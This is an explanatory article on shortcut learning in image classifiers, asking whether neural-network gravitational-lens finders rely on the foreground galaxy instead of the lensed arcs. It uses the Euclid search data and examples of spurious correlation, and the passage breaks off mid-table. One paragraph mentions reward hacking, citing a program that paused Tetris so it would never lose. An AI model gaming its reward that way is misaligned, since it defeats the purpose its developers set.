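# Shortcut features in image classifiers: when a gravitational-lens finder recognises the foreground galaxy and not the lensing

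## Gravitational lenses and the networks that search for them

Modern image classifiers learn from labelled examples how to assign labels to pictures. The rule they learn may depend on something other than what the label means, and machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Astronomers run this risk when they train neural networks to find strong gravitational lenses, systems in which a massive foreground galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into arcs. The foreground galaxy appears in almost every picture of a lens and is usually bigger and brighter than the arcs, so a network might do well in training by recognising the galaxy and ignoring the lensing.

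### What a strong lens looks like

Mass bends light. When a massive galaxy (the deflector) lies almost exactly between an observer and a more distant galaxy (the source), light from the source travels around the deflector along several paths. The observer sees several images of the source, or sees it stretched into arcs, or into a ring if the alignment is very close. These features are the lensing signal. They typically appear at an angular distance from the deflector's centre called the Einstein radius, which grows with the deflector's mass. Astronomers value lenses partly because this radius gives a direct measure of a galaxy's total mass, including dark matter.

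Most lenses pair a massive red elliptical with a blue, star-forming source, according to *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026), the overview of the largest lens catalogue so far. An elliptical is a smooth, rounded galaxy of old stars, so images of lenses usually show a reddish glow with thin blue arcs around it.

The arcs are small. The median Einstein radius in that catalogue is 0.85 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and the search images are 10 arcseconds, or 100 pixels, on each side. A complete ring of that radius, two pixels thick, covers about 107 of the 10,000 pixels, or roughly 1 percent of the image, and most lenses show only part of a ring.

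### Why most deflectors are large ellipticals

Spirals and other star-forming galaxies outnumber ellipticals but make up only 10 to 20 percent of lenses, according to *Varstrometry for Off-nucleus and Dual Subkiloparsec AGN (VODKA)* (2026), a study of three lensed quasars. A review, *Searching for strong gravitational lenses* (2023), gives a ratio of about seven ellipticals to one spiral among lensing galaxies.

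The main reason is the lensing cross section. *The Sloan Lens ACS Survey. XIII* (2017) defines it as the area, on the plane where the source lies, within which the source must sit to produce at least two images. For a simple model of a galaxy's mass, an earlier paper from the same survey, *The Sloan Lens ACS Survey. I*, gives the Einstein radius and the cross section as

$$\theta_E = 4\pi\,\frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,\frac{D_{LS}}{D_S}, \qquad \text{cross section} = \pi\theta_E^2 .$$

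Here $\sigma$ is the velocity dispersion, the spread in the speeds of the galaxy's stars, which rises with the galaxy's mass; $c$ is the speed of light; $D_{LS}$ is the distance from deflector to source; and $D_S$ is the distance from observer to source. The cross section grows as the fourth power of $\sigma$. A galaxy with $\sigma$ = 250 km/s and $D_{LS}/D_S$ = 0.5 has an Einstein radius of about 0.9 arcseconds. Halving $\sigma$ reduces the radius to about 0.22 arcseconds and the cross section by a factor of sixteen.

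Despite this growth, the heaviest objects are too scarce to account for most lensing. *Strong Lensing by Galaxies* (2010) reports that galaxies with velocity dispersions above 300 km/s are rare, and that most known deflectors lie between 200 and 300 km/s. Groups and clusters of galaxies are heavier but far less numerous. *LSST Science Book, Version 2.0* (2009), written for the Rubin Observatory's sky survey, puts the peak of the total lensing probability at around 220 km/s.

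Some lenses are harder to see, which adds to the imbalance. Even Euclid, the European space telescope behind the new catalogue, resolves lenses only down to a radius of about 0.4 arcseconds, so an arc at 0.2 arcseconds would blur into its deflector. Arcs are also harder to pick out against spiral arms and dust than against the smooth light of an elliptical.

The link between lenses and large ellipticals is therefore physical, and is strengthened by which lenses observers can see. But very few large ellipticals are recognisable lenses. For *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B* (2025), experts inspected 11,660 Euclid images of massive galaxies, chosen for a velocity dispersion above 180 km/s, and found 78 likely lenses, about one in 150.

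### From an image to a score

Most lens finders are convolutional neural networks, which take an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in each colour band. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. For example, if each row of a three-by-three filter holds the weights −1, 2, −1, the sum is zero over a patch of uniform brightness 5. If the middle column has brightness 9 instead, the sum is 24. This filter detects thin vertical lines, and others detect edges, curves or smooth gradients.

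A layer applies many filters at once, and the next layer applies its own filters to the results, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. *An extended catalog of galaxy-galaxy strong gravitational lenses discovered in DES* (Jacobs, Collett and colleagues, 2019) uses a network with four such layers on images from the Dark Energy Survey. After each of these layers, the network sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in every two-by-two block, which shrinks the grid. Two further layers of 1,024 units each combine the remaining values. The last step of a lens finder turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, commonly with the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives 0.5 for a total $z$ of 0 and 0.95 for a total of 3.

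A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other from the start. Euclid's search used one transformer and four convolutional networks. Four of the five received only a single broad optical band (Vincken, Lines and colleagues, 2026, *Learning machine learning*), so they could not use the colour contrast between red galaxy and blue arc.

Training sets the network's weights. The training program gives the network a labelled image, compares the score $p$ with the label and computes a loss, a number that is small when the two agree. A common choice is $-\ln p$ for a positive example (an image labelled "lens") and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a negative one. For a lens, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Jacobs and colleagues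 averaged these adjustments over batches of 128 images and used training sets of up to 200,000 images, half positive and half negative. They also tracked the loss on a validation set, images not used to adjust the weights, and stopped training when that loss had shown no real improvement over six passes through the training data.

Each label applies to the whole image, and the loss does not mark the arcs as the part that matters. Training therefore favours any change to the network that lowers the loss, regardless of which pixels the change relies on.

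### Where the positive examples come from

A network with millions of weights needs tens of thousands of training examples or more. Negatives are plentiful because almost every galaxy is one, although the choice of which to include in the training set matters a great deal. Only about 200 real lenses with Euclid images were available when the Euclid team prepared its first search (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025, *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C*), so most of the positives had to be simulated.

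For the largest Euclid set, the simulators began with real images of luminous red galaxies, the most massive ellipticals, whose distances and velocity dispersions earlier surveys had measured. They paired each galaxy with a background source from Hubble Space Telescope images, choosing pairs that would give an Einstein radius between 0.5 and 2 arcseconds. They used a model of the galaxy's mass to calculate how the source's light would bend. They then blurred the resulting arcs to match Euclid's optics, resampled them to Euclid's pixel size and added them to the original image. They reused each galaxy in four orientations, producing 11,057 simulated lenses. Jacobs and colleagues had earlier used a similar method with 88,307 luminous red galaxies, tracing the light of three simulated sources behind each.

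Positive examples of this kind combine simulated arcs with a real galaxy. Two of the three Euclid simulation sets used only bright luminous red galaxies as deflectors. The third covered a wider range of types and masses but was less physically realistic.

Networks perform worse on real lenses than on simulated ones. In *From simulations to sky*, Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on simulations. It recovered up to 92 percent of simulated lenses with no false positives, but on real Euclid data it found half the lenses, and 24 percent of the objects it flagged were lenses. The researchers attribute this to networks learning statistical quirks of the simulated images, such as noise patterns, that real lenses lack. Adding real lenses and non-lenses to the training data raised the expected yield by 25 to 30 percent, and most of the networks in the latest search were trained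 on both simulated and real data.

### Measuring a lens finder

Scores are continuous, so a user must choose a threshold and treat everything above it as flagged. Suppose a search covers 10,000 objects with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Non-lenses | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

- **Base rate**, the share of lenses among all objects searched: 10 of 10,000, or 0.1 percent.
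- **Recall**, the share of lenses that the network flags: 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Astronomers often call it completeness.
- **False positive rate**, the share of non-lenses that it flags: 100 of 9,990, or 1 percent.
- **Precision**, the share of flagged objects that are lenses: 8 of 108, or 7 percent. Astronomers often call it purity.

A network that is right about 99 percent of non-lenses still produces a list that is 93 percent wrong, because non-lenses are so numerous. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

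$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)} .$$

Real base rates are lower than in the table. *Enhancing deep-learning models* (Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at about one lens per 10,000 scored Euclid images. At that rate, the same network's precision falls below 1 percent. For half the flagged objects to be lenses, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 8 in 100,000. Fogliardi and colleagues point out that the main difficulty is then non-lenses that resemble lenses, which fill the top of the ranking, rather than ordinary galaxies.

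Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. In validation tests for Euclid's first search, the best network could find 35 percent of the known lenses with almost no false positives. At a threshold low enough to find 60 percent, only one in five of the objects it selected was a lens.

### The Euclid search of 2026

Euclid's first full data release came out in November 2026. It covers about 2,000 square degrees, roughly a twentieth of the sky, and contains some 900 million detected sources. The lens search, ECLIPSE, first used simple cuts on brightness and compactness to remove stars and any galaxies too faint to show lensing. All five networks then scored the remaining 68 million objects.

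In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) first calibrated the networks on a separate 50 square degrees, because a score of 0.9 from one network need not mean the same as 0.9 from another. They then went down each network's ranking to the point where only about 8 percent of objects were still likely to be lenses. Around 220,000 objects selected this way, together with 50,000 drawn at random, went to Space Warps, a website where nearly 7,000 volunteers classified the images. About 30,000 candidates reached the experts, who graded each one A (sure lens), B (probable), C (possible) or X (non-lens). The very highest-scoring objects skipped the volunteers and went straight to the experts, and Holloway and colleagues estimate that this route accounts for 60 percent of the grade A lenses.

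The catalogue lists 15,072 high-confidence candidates (6,073 grade A and 8,999 grade B), more than all earlier catalogues combined. The grades are expert opinions based on images, and the experts often disagreed. Few candidates have the spectra that would confirm them as lenses by showing two galaxies at different distances.

The team found five grade A and 16 grade B lenses among the 50,000 objects in the random sample, which helps show how many the search missed. From these and smaller samples, Lines and colleagues estimate that the search recovered 81 percent of grade A lenses, but only 43 percent of grades A and B together. A search's selection function is the probability that it finds a lens with given properties. The team measured this for the human stages by adding simulated lenses to the images people inspected, and people often missed those with faint arcs. The team has not measured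 the selection function for the networks, which respond differently to simulated and real lenses.

The networks clearly can find lenses, and for two of them the experts rejected none of the 1,000 highest-scoring objects. A network that responded only to massive galaxies could hardly do this, because only about one such galaxy in 150 is a lens. But a network can respond to both the arcs and the galaxy, and a list of successes does not show how much each contributes to the score. Vincken and colleagues leave open how much one of the five networks, whose false positives include many bright ellipticals, relies on the foreground galaxy.

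## What makes a cue a shortcut, and whether the foreground galaxy is one

When a lens finder responds to the foreground galaxy, that may be a mistake, or it may be sensible, because strong lensing needs a massive galaxy. Deciding which requires a definition of a shortcut, and researchers have several. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, name five bodies of work on much the same failure. Researchers in each mostly cite one another. One group calls the failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.

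### Correlations, biased collections and learned rules

A cue is any property of an image that a classifier can use to predict the label. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but fails where the classifier is meant to work. This correlation is in the images whether or not anyone trains a classifier on them.

Spurious correlations often come from dataset bias, which arises from how people gather images. For example, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) point out in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that photographers prefer well-lit, well-focused pictures with the subject in the centre. Other spurious correlations already exist in nature. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so even an unbiased collection of cow photographs would link the two, however many photographs it contained. Lens finding has both kinds of correlation. For physical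 reasons, lenses tend to be large ellipticals, and the people who simulated lenses for training strengthened this correlation by building most of them on luminous red galaxies.

A shortcut is a rule learned by a model that relies on such a cue instead of the intended evidence. The correlation can be present in the data without any model exploiting it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small experiment in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star sat in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network had three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every value from the layer before and can weight each pixel position separately. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When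 the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where stars and moons appear and nothing useful about what they look like.

Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere, though elsewhere in the paper they say only that convolutions make position harder to use. The training images would have contained the same correlation, so a training set that pairs "lens" with "large elliptical" does not prove that a particular lens finder uses the pairing. But a convolutional design does not prevent a lens finder from using it, since the filters can detect a bright, smooth galaxy as easily as anything else.

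### Rules that pass the usual test

Researchers normally split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts then follow the same distribution, meaning that they contain the same cues and labels in the same proportions. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by what happens when a test departs from that arrangement. Their scheme sorts decision rules by the tests they pass, and the stars and moons supply an example of nearly every kind:

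| Rule | Training images | New images, same distribution | New images, different distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training image | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position, or count white pixels | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Counting white pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars, but it fails once sizes vary, just as classifying by position fails once positions vary. These two rules are shortcuts, and shape is the intended rule. A test drawn from the training distribution cannot distinguish the shortcuts from the intended rule, however many images it contains. Neither can training, because nothing in the training images favours shape over position.

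The phrase "different distribution" in this account is too vague, because any rule fails on some set of images. Even the shape rule would fail if somebody drew moons with five points. Bell and Wang (2024) raise this objection in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, a survey of 287 papers. They found that researchers often require a correlation to generalise but rarely specify to which images. Someone therefore has to decide which changes the classifier should withstand. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

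### Cows on beaches and X-rays from new hospitals

The standard illustration of a shortcut is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. It comes from three photographs that Beery and colleagues submitted to a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". The opposite error also occurs, and Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

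Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured error rates in the same paper. They used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so each camera's background hardly changes. They trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19 percent of new pictures from those locations and 41 percent of pictures from nine unfamiliar ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the errors to 8 and 20 percent, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar locations roughly halved. This is consistent with the background causing some of the errors, but cropping also makes every animal easier to recognise, so the test doesn't isolate the background's effect.

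The evidence is better for a pneumonia classifier that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained it on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied about 91 percent of the images with pneumonia and only 20 percent of those without it, so a rule based only on the hospital could do well.

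Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new images from the two systems together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital does not help. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

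They then manipulated the correlation directly by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and varying how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent. When the two systems had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the same systems and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The rise on the same systems is well beyond chance, and it came from making the hospital more informative about pneumonia without changing the signs of the disease.

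Many retellings add that the pneumonia classifier worked by spotting a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The picture behind this story came from a second network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. That network was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and it could usually identify the hospital from any of several dozen regions of the X-ray, with or without the token. The hospital was therefore easy to identify from the image, but the evidence that the pneumonia classifier used this information comes from the experiment with the altered rates.

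### Failures that resemble shortcuts

Overfitting, the second row of the table above, occurs when a model learns peculiarities of its training images and does worse on new images from the same source, so ordinary testing reveals it. The pneumonia classifier did very well on new images from its own hospitals, and Zech and colleagues stress that its failure elsewhere was therefore a different problem from overfitting.

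Label noise means that some labels are wrong. One source is the expert grades of the Euclid search, where Lines and colleagues report a grade A candidate whose arc appears to lie at the same distance as the supposed deflector, which suggests that it is not a lens. Random mistakes of this kind make learning harder without favouring any particular cue. A shortcut can also form when every label is right, as it did with the stars and moons. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can create a spurious correlation. The labelling program for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist even raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals, which may explain part of the high rate there.

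An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Shortcuts cause errors even on unaltered images, but the two problems overlap. The slight alterations often act on patterns that predict the label in the training data, and Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning.

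Goal misgeneralisation concerns agents, meaning systems that choose actions. During training, an agent may learn a goal that coincides with the intended one, and then pursue it competently in situations where the two differ. This resembles a shortcut, since training fails to distinguish between two candidate rules or goals. But a lens finder takes no actions and only assigns a score to an image, so it can have the wrong rule without having a wrong goal. Reward hacking differs from both because the agent exploits a flaw in the reward itself. Geirhos and colleagues cite, for example, a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose.

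### Correlated but not causal

A spurious correlation usually means a correlation without causation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from statistics, where it covers coincidences and links that arise through a third variable. Delzer and Bender write of confounders that have no causal link to the target. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of test images for classifiers, uses a definition in which neither the cue nor the class causes the other.

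Few researchers apply this standard. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang surveyed, 12 defined spuriousness in causal terms. The most common concern was whether the correlation generalises (126 papers), followed by whether the cue is relevant to the task (104), whether relying on it does harm (80), and whether a human would use it (53). Many papers fall under more than one heading.

Grass and hospital tokens fit the causal definition well, because grass does not make an animal a cow and a metal token does not cause a lung infection. The deflector does not fit it, because its mass bends the light and there would be no arcs without it. Under the two-way version, a network that flagged every massive elliptical would be using a causal feature, not a spurious correlation, even though more than 99 percent of the objects it flagged would not be recognisable lenses.

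On a stricter reading of the causal definition, the galaxy is a shortcut after all, because the telescope records the galaxy's light, while its mass causes the lensing. Heavy galaxies tend to be bright and also tend to be lenses, so appearance and lensing are correlated through mass. Bell and Wang discuss a similar case, in which the brightness of the night and the range of the tides both follow the phase of the moon. Brighter nights do not move the sea, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, yet a person could predict the tides from it fairly well. Whether the causal definition makes the galaxy a shortcut therefore depends on whether the cue is taken to be its light or its mass. Either way, the definition does not settle whether a lens finder should use the galaxy.

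Joshi, Pan and He (2022) offer something more useful in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Writing about text classifiers, they replace the single question of causation with two probabilities:

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{label changes if the cue is replaced} \mid \text{cue present, label positive})$$

$$\text{PS} = P(\text{label turns positive if the cue is added} \mid \text{cue absent, label negative})$$

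PN is the probability of necessity and PS the probability of sufficiency. When a program decides whether a film review is favourable, the director's name has a low PN and a low PS, because swapping one name for another does not change the verdict. When a program decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" can have a high PN, since deleting it often removes the contradiction, but its PS is low, since many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as 1 − PS, which makes both cues spurious, but they want a model to ignore the first and use the second.

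The deflector behaves like "not". Take a massive galaxy out of a lens, mass included, and the lensing disappears, so PN is close to 1. For PS, the share of massive galaxies in Euclid images that are likely lenses gives a rough stand-in: about one in 150, or 0.007. The spuriousness is then about 0.993, very near the maximum, for a cue that lensing cannot do without. (The value of PN belongs to mass and not to type. Replace an elliptical with an equally heavy disc galaxy and the system is still a lens.)

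According to Joshi and colleagues, even an ideal model has to rely on this kind of cue, and the reliance becomes a fault when the model neglects the other evidence the label requires. Their claim that an ideal model needs the cue is weaker for lenses than for language. A reader who misses the word "not" usually cannot recover the meaning any other way, whereas arcs that curve around a common centre already imply that something massive sits there.

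### The galaxy as evidence

An estimate of the chance that an image shows a lens should take the foreground galaxy into account. In the random sample from the Euclid search, Lines and colleagues found about one grade A or B lens per 2,400 objects, compared with one per 150 among massive galaxies. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but learning that an object is a massive galaxy raises the odds of a lens about sixteenfold.

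The galaxy's mass matters most when the arcs are unclear. Suppose a faint curved smudge appears 100 times as often in lenses as in non-lenses, regardless of the type of galaxy. Beside a random object, the smudge raises the chance of a lens from one in 2,400 to about 4 percent. Beside a massive galaxy, it raises the chance from one in 150 to about 40 percent. An astronomer with limited telescope time should follow up the second smudge first, and a network that ranked the two equally would discard useful information. The link between massive galaxies and lenses also comes from the physics of lensing, not from an accident of how the data were collected, so it should hold in any survey.

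The argument against relying on the foreground galaxy is that it gives little help with the task the network is needed for. Astronomers can already pick out massive ellipticals from catalogued brightness and colour. They need the network to find the one massive galaxy in 150 that is a recognisable lens. Lines and colleagues found that the deflectors in the Euclid catalogue are largely representative of massive galaxies that have stopped forming stars, and that they follow the usual relation between mass and size. The galaxy does carry some information, because one with a velocity dispersion of 250 km/s has 2.4 times the lensing cross section of one at 200 km/s, but that factor is small compared with the odds of 149 to 1 against a massive galaxy being a recognisable lens.

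Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often contain tubes. A network could learn to detect the tube, and since doctors everywhere use them, it might perform well at every hospital. It would still be nearly useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis have no tube yet. In the same way, a network that relies on the deflector could perform well across surveys and still fail on the galaxies astronomers need it to sort.

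These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different amounts of reliance. If the galaxy and the arcs are roughly independent pieces of evidence, their effects on the log odds add:

$$\ln(\text{odds of a lens}) = \ln(\text{base odds}) + \ln(\text{factor for the galaxy}) + \ln(\text{factor for the arcs}) .$$

With a factor of 16 for the galaxy, a massive elliptical has less than a 1 percent chance of being a lens before arcs are considered. The absence of arcs lowers that chance further, so no sensible threshold would flag the galaxy. A network that weighted the galaxy this way would be using it properly. The problem arises if the network learns a much larger factor. The link between the galaxy and lensing is real, but the choice of non-lenses in the training set can make it look far stronger than it is in the sky.

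Geirhos and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which standard networks classify a cat as an elephant when its fur has been replaced by elephant skin. Skin texture is a real attribute of elephants, so it is reasonable to use it, but it is a mistake to treat it as sufficient and ignore the shape.

### Three criteria applied to three awkward objects

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a cue is spurious usually depends on what a developer or user wants, and rarely on the data alone. That is probably right, but we can still compare criteria to see where they disagree. The first criterion is intervention, or whether the correct label changes when only the cue changes. The second is discrimination, or whether the cue still separates lenses from non-lenses among the objects being searched. The third is intent, or whether the cue is the kind of evidence the user meant the classifier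 to use. In the table, the cue is the visible appearance of the foreground galaxy.

| Object | Intervention | Discrimination | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptical with no lensed source | Label stays "not a lens" | Useful among all objects, barely useful among massive ellipticals | Not the evidence meant |
| Lens with a disc galaxy as deflector | Label stays "lens" | Right on average for discs, wrong for this one | Not the evidence meant |
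| Arc with no visible deflector | Unclear | A missing galaxy usually does count against a lens | Depends on the user |

*Spawrious* proposes that a correlated cue becomes harmful when it is enough by itself to trigger a prediction even though the object is absent from the image. The clearest case is a high score for an elliptical with no arcs, which fits that description exactly. Only discrimination gives a mixed answer, which depends on the stage of the search. The cue helps reduce 68 million objects to a manageable number but is almost useless for ranking the massive ellipticals that remain.

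A lens finder that favours elliptical galaxies could miss lenses whose foreground galaxy is a disc. Lines and colleagues list 1,060 candidate lenses in which the foreground galaxy is a disc seen at a steep angle. They treat this as a lower limit, because discs seen face-on are hard to tell from ellipticals. Before Euclid, astronomers knew of only a few tens of edge-on disc lenses. Discs are less likely than ellipticals to be lenses, so a network that gives them lower scores will be right more often than not. But astronomers want disc lenses because they are unusual. Comparing them with elliptical lenses shows how the share of dark matter varies with galaxy type, and a search that favoured ellipticals would distort the comparison.

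The criteria for a shortcut differ most in how they classify arcs without a visible deflector. In one Euclid candidate, the deflector is so red that it looks faint in the visible-light images the search relied on, although it is obvious in the near-infrared. A network that used only the visible band, as most of the Euclid networks did, could have scored this system too low if it required a bright galaxy.

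Yet the search also turned up about 20 rings with nothing visible at the centre in any band, and the experts graded most of them as non-lenses. Lines and colleagues think these are probably collisional rings, which form when one galaxy plunges through the disc of another and sets off an expanding wave of star formation. All of them have a companion galaxy nearby. In the one case with spectra of both ring and companion, the two lie at almost the same redshift (0.7718 and 0.7732), so they are neighbours rather than a source far behind a deflector. The experts seem to have been right to treat the missing galaxy as one reason for doubt. A network that also marks down rings with no central galaxy would suit a user who wants a clean catalogue, but not a user looking for deflectors made almost entirely of dark matter, for which there is no evidence so far at this scale.

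Intervening on the cue is ambiguous here because it can mean changing the picture or changing the system in the sky. If the galaxy's light is erased from the picture of a real lens, the system is still a lens, but the edited picture resembles the empty rings that experts reject. Joshi and colleagues identify the same difficulty in text. When a cue is necessary for the label, changing it may rightly change the answer, so a shift in the model's output does not prove a fault. They suggest holding the cue fixed and comparing examples with different labels.

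That comparison can also mislead, as they show with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When one sentence does follow from another, the two typically share much of their wording, but shared wording does not guarantee that one follows. The model was right on 56 percent of one set of high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow, and on 94 percent of another such set. The first set contained grammatical constructions that were rare in the training data, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the model's apparent reliance on overlap.

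For a lens finder, the equivalent test compares massive ellipticals that have arcs with similar ellipticals that have none. If the network gives high scores to both, it is using the galaxy as a substitute for the arcs. If it gives an elliptical without arcs a low score, but slightly higher than a spiral without arcs, the difference may only reflect the higher odds that a massive elliptical is a lens.

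## How the choice of non-lens examples makes the galaxy predictive

A network is more likely to give a low score to an elliptical without arcs if its training set includes many such galaxies labelled as non-lenses. For the Dark Energy Survey, Jacobs and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of lens but two kinds of non-lens. With simple assumptions, we can calculate how well the foreground galaxy predicts the label in each case.

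### The same lenses, two kinds of non-lens

*Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2022) calls the two training sets A and B. In both, the positive examples are large ellipticals with light from a simulated source added. The negatives in set A are the same kind of elliptical with no source added, while those in set B are random objects from the survey, including ellipticals, spirals, merging galaxies and stars. Each set has about 150,000 positives and a similar number of negatives.

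Every image in set A contains an elliptical, so its presence gives no information about the label. The classes differ only in the added light. In set B, every positive contains a large elliptical and most negatives do not, so the galaxy alone is strong evidence for the label "lens". Jacobs and colleagues knew this when they described the sets, calling the elliptical in set B "discriminative".

The design comes from a search for very distant lenses, which Jacobs, Collett and colleagues (2018) describe in *Finding high-redshift strong lenses in DES using convolutional neural networks*. They simulated the deflectors as well as the sources, giving every deflector the colours of a galaxy whose stars are 10 billion years old. Real ellipticals vary more, so a network could have separated lenses from non-lenses by recognising the artificial galaxies. Set A prevents this by putting the artificial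 galaxies in both classes, so that any error in their colours is the same in lenses and non-lenses.

The order of the steps also mattered. The researchers discarded simulated systems whose arcs would be too small or faint to detect before making images of the remaining systems with and without the source. If they had discarded systems only from the positives, the lenses would have had heavier deflectors than the non-lenses, because heavier galaxies produce larger Einstein radii. The galaxy's brightness would then have helped predict the label even though both classes contained only ellipticals.

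In their 2019 search, Jacobs and colleagues trained four new networks, pairing each of two kinds of deflector (simulated ellipticals and real luminous red galaxies) with each of the two kinds of negative. Using real deflectors noticeably improved the candidates. They concluded that the earlier networks had relied too heavily on some property of the simulations.

Set A cannot remove every such property, because all of its positives contain simulated source light and none of its negatives do. A classifier could still identify the positives from any error in the shape, colour or blurring of the simulated arcs.

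### Why the searches also needed set B

Set A contains no spiral galaxies, and almost every curved blue feature in it is a lensed source, so training on set A alone doesn't teach a network to tell an arc from a spiral arm. In their 2018 paper, Jacobs and colleagues say that such a network's response to a spiral is undefined. Spirals and mergers are common in the sky, and set B provides thousands of them labelled as non-lenses. In 2022 Jacobs and colleagues called set B essential for balancing the unrealistic simplicity of set A.

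The researchers drew the negatives for set B from the catalogue they planned to search. For the 2019 search, the catalogue contained 7.9 million of the survey's 300 million objects, all with colours similar to those of simulated lenses. They expected only a few hundred of these to be lenses, so a random sample would contain hardly any. They do not report what share of the sample were large ellipticals, and the calculation below depends on that number.

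In the 2018 search, Jacobs and colleagues trained ten networks on set A and ten on set B, rather than combining the two kinds of negative in one training set, and averaged the scores within each group. They inspected an object only if both averages passed their thresholds, which they could adjust separately. They selected one batch of 3,582 images by requiring an average above 0.65 from the set A networks and above 0.1 from the set B networks.

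### A worked example with two cues

Suppose an image can contain only two cues. Cue E is a large elliptical galaxy, and cue S is a visible arc or something that looks like one. All the lenses have E and 90 percent have S, because some simulated arcs are too faint to see. Among the non-lenses in set B, 5 percent have E and, independently, 5 percent have S. The numbers are invented, but the arrangement matches set B.

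Half the training images are lenses. The posterior, meaning the probability of a lens given the cues, is therefore

$$P(\text{lens} \mid \text{cues}) = \frac{P(\text{cues} \mid \text{lens})}{P(\text{cues} \mid \text{lens}) + P(\text{cues} \mid \text{non-lens})} .$$

For an elliptical with no arc, the numerator is 0.10. Among the non-lenses, this combination has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the posterior is 0.10 / 0.1475, or about 0.68. The same calculation gives the other columns:

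| | E and S | E only | S only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lenses | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of non-lenses | 0.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.25% |
| Posterior | 0.997 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

The most accurate rule calls an image a lens whenever the posterior is above 0.5. That happens only for the two combinations that include an elliptical, so the rule amounts to looking for the elliptical and ignoring the arc. It classifies every lens and 95 percent of the non-lenses correctly, for an accuracy of 97.5 percent.

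A classifier that looks only for an arc is right 92.5 percent of the time. Requiring both cues, which is closest to what an astronomer wants, gives 94.9 percent. This rule rejects nearly all the non-lenses, but it also rejects the tenth of lenses whose arcs are not visible. In a balanced training set, missing those lenses lowers accuracy more than rejecting the extra non-lenses raises it.

In set A, every non-lens has an elliptical too. Suppose that 5 percent of them still have something that looks like an arc, such as a blue neighbour. The accuracies are then:

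| Call it a lens if the image has | Set B | Set A |
|---|---|---|
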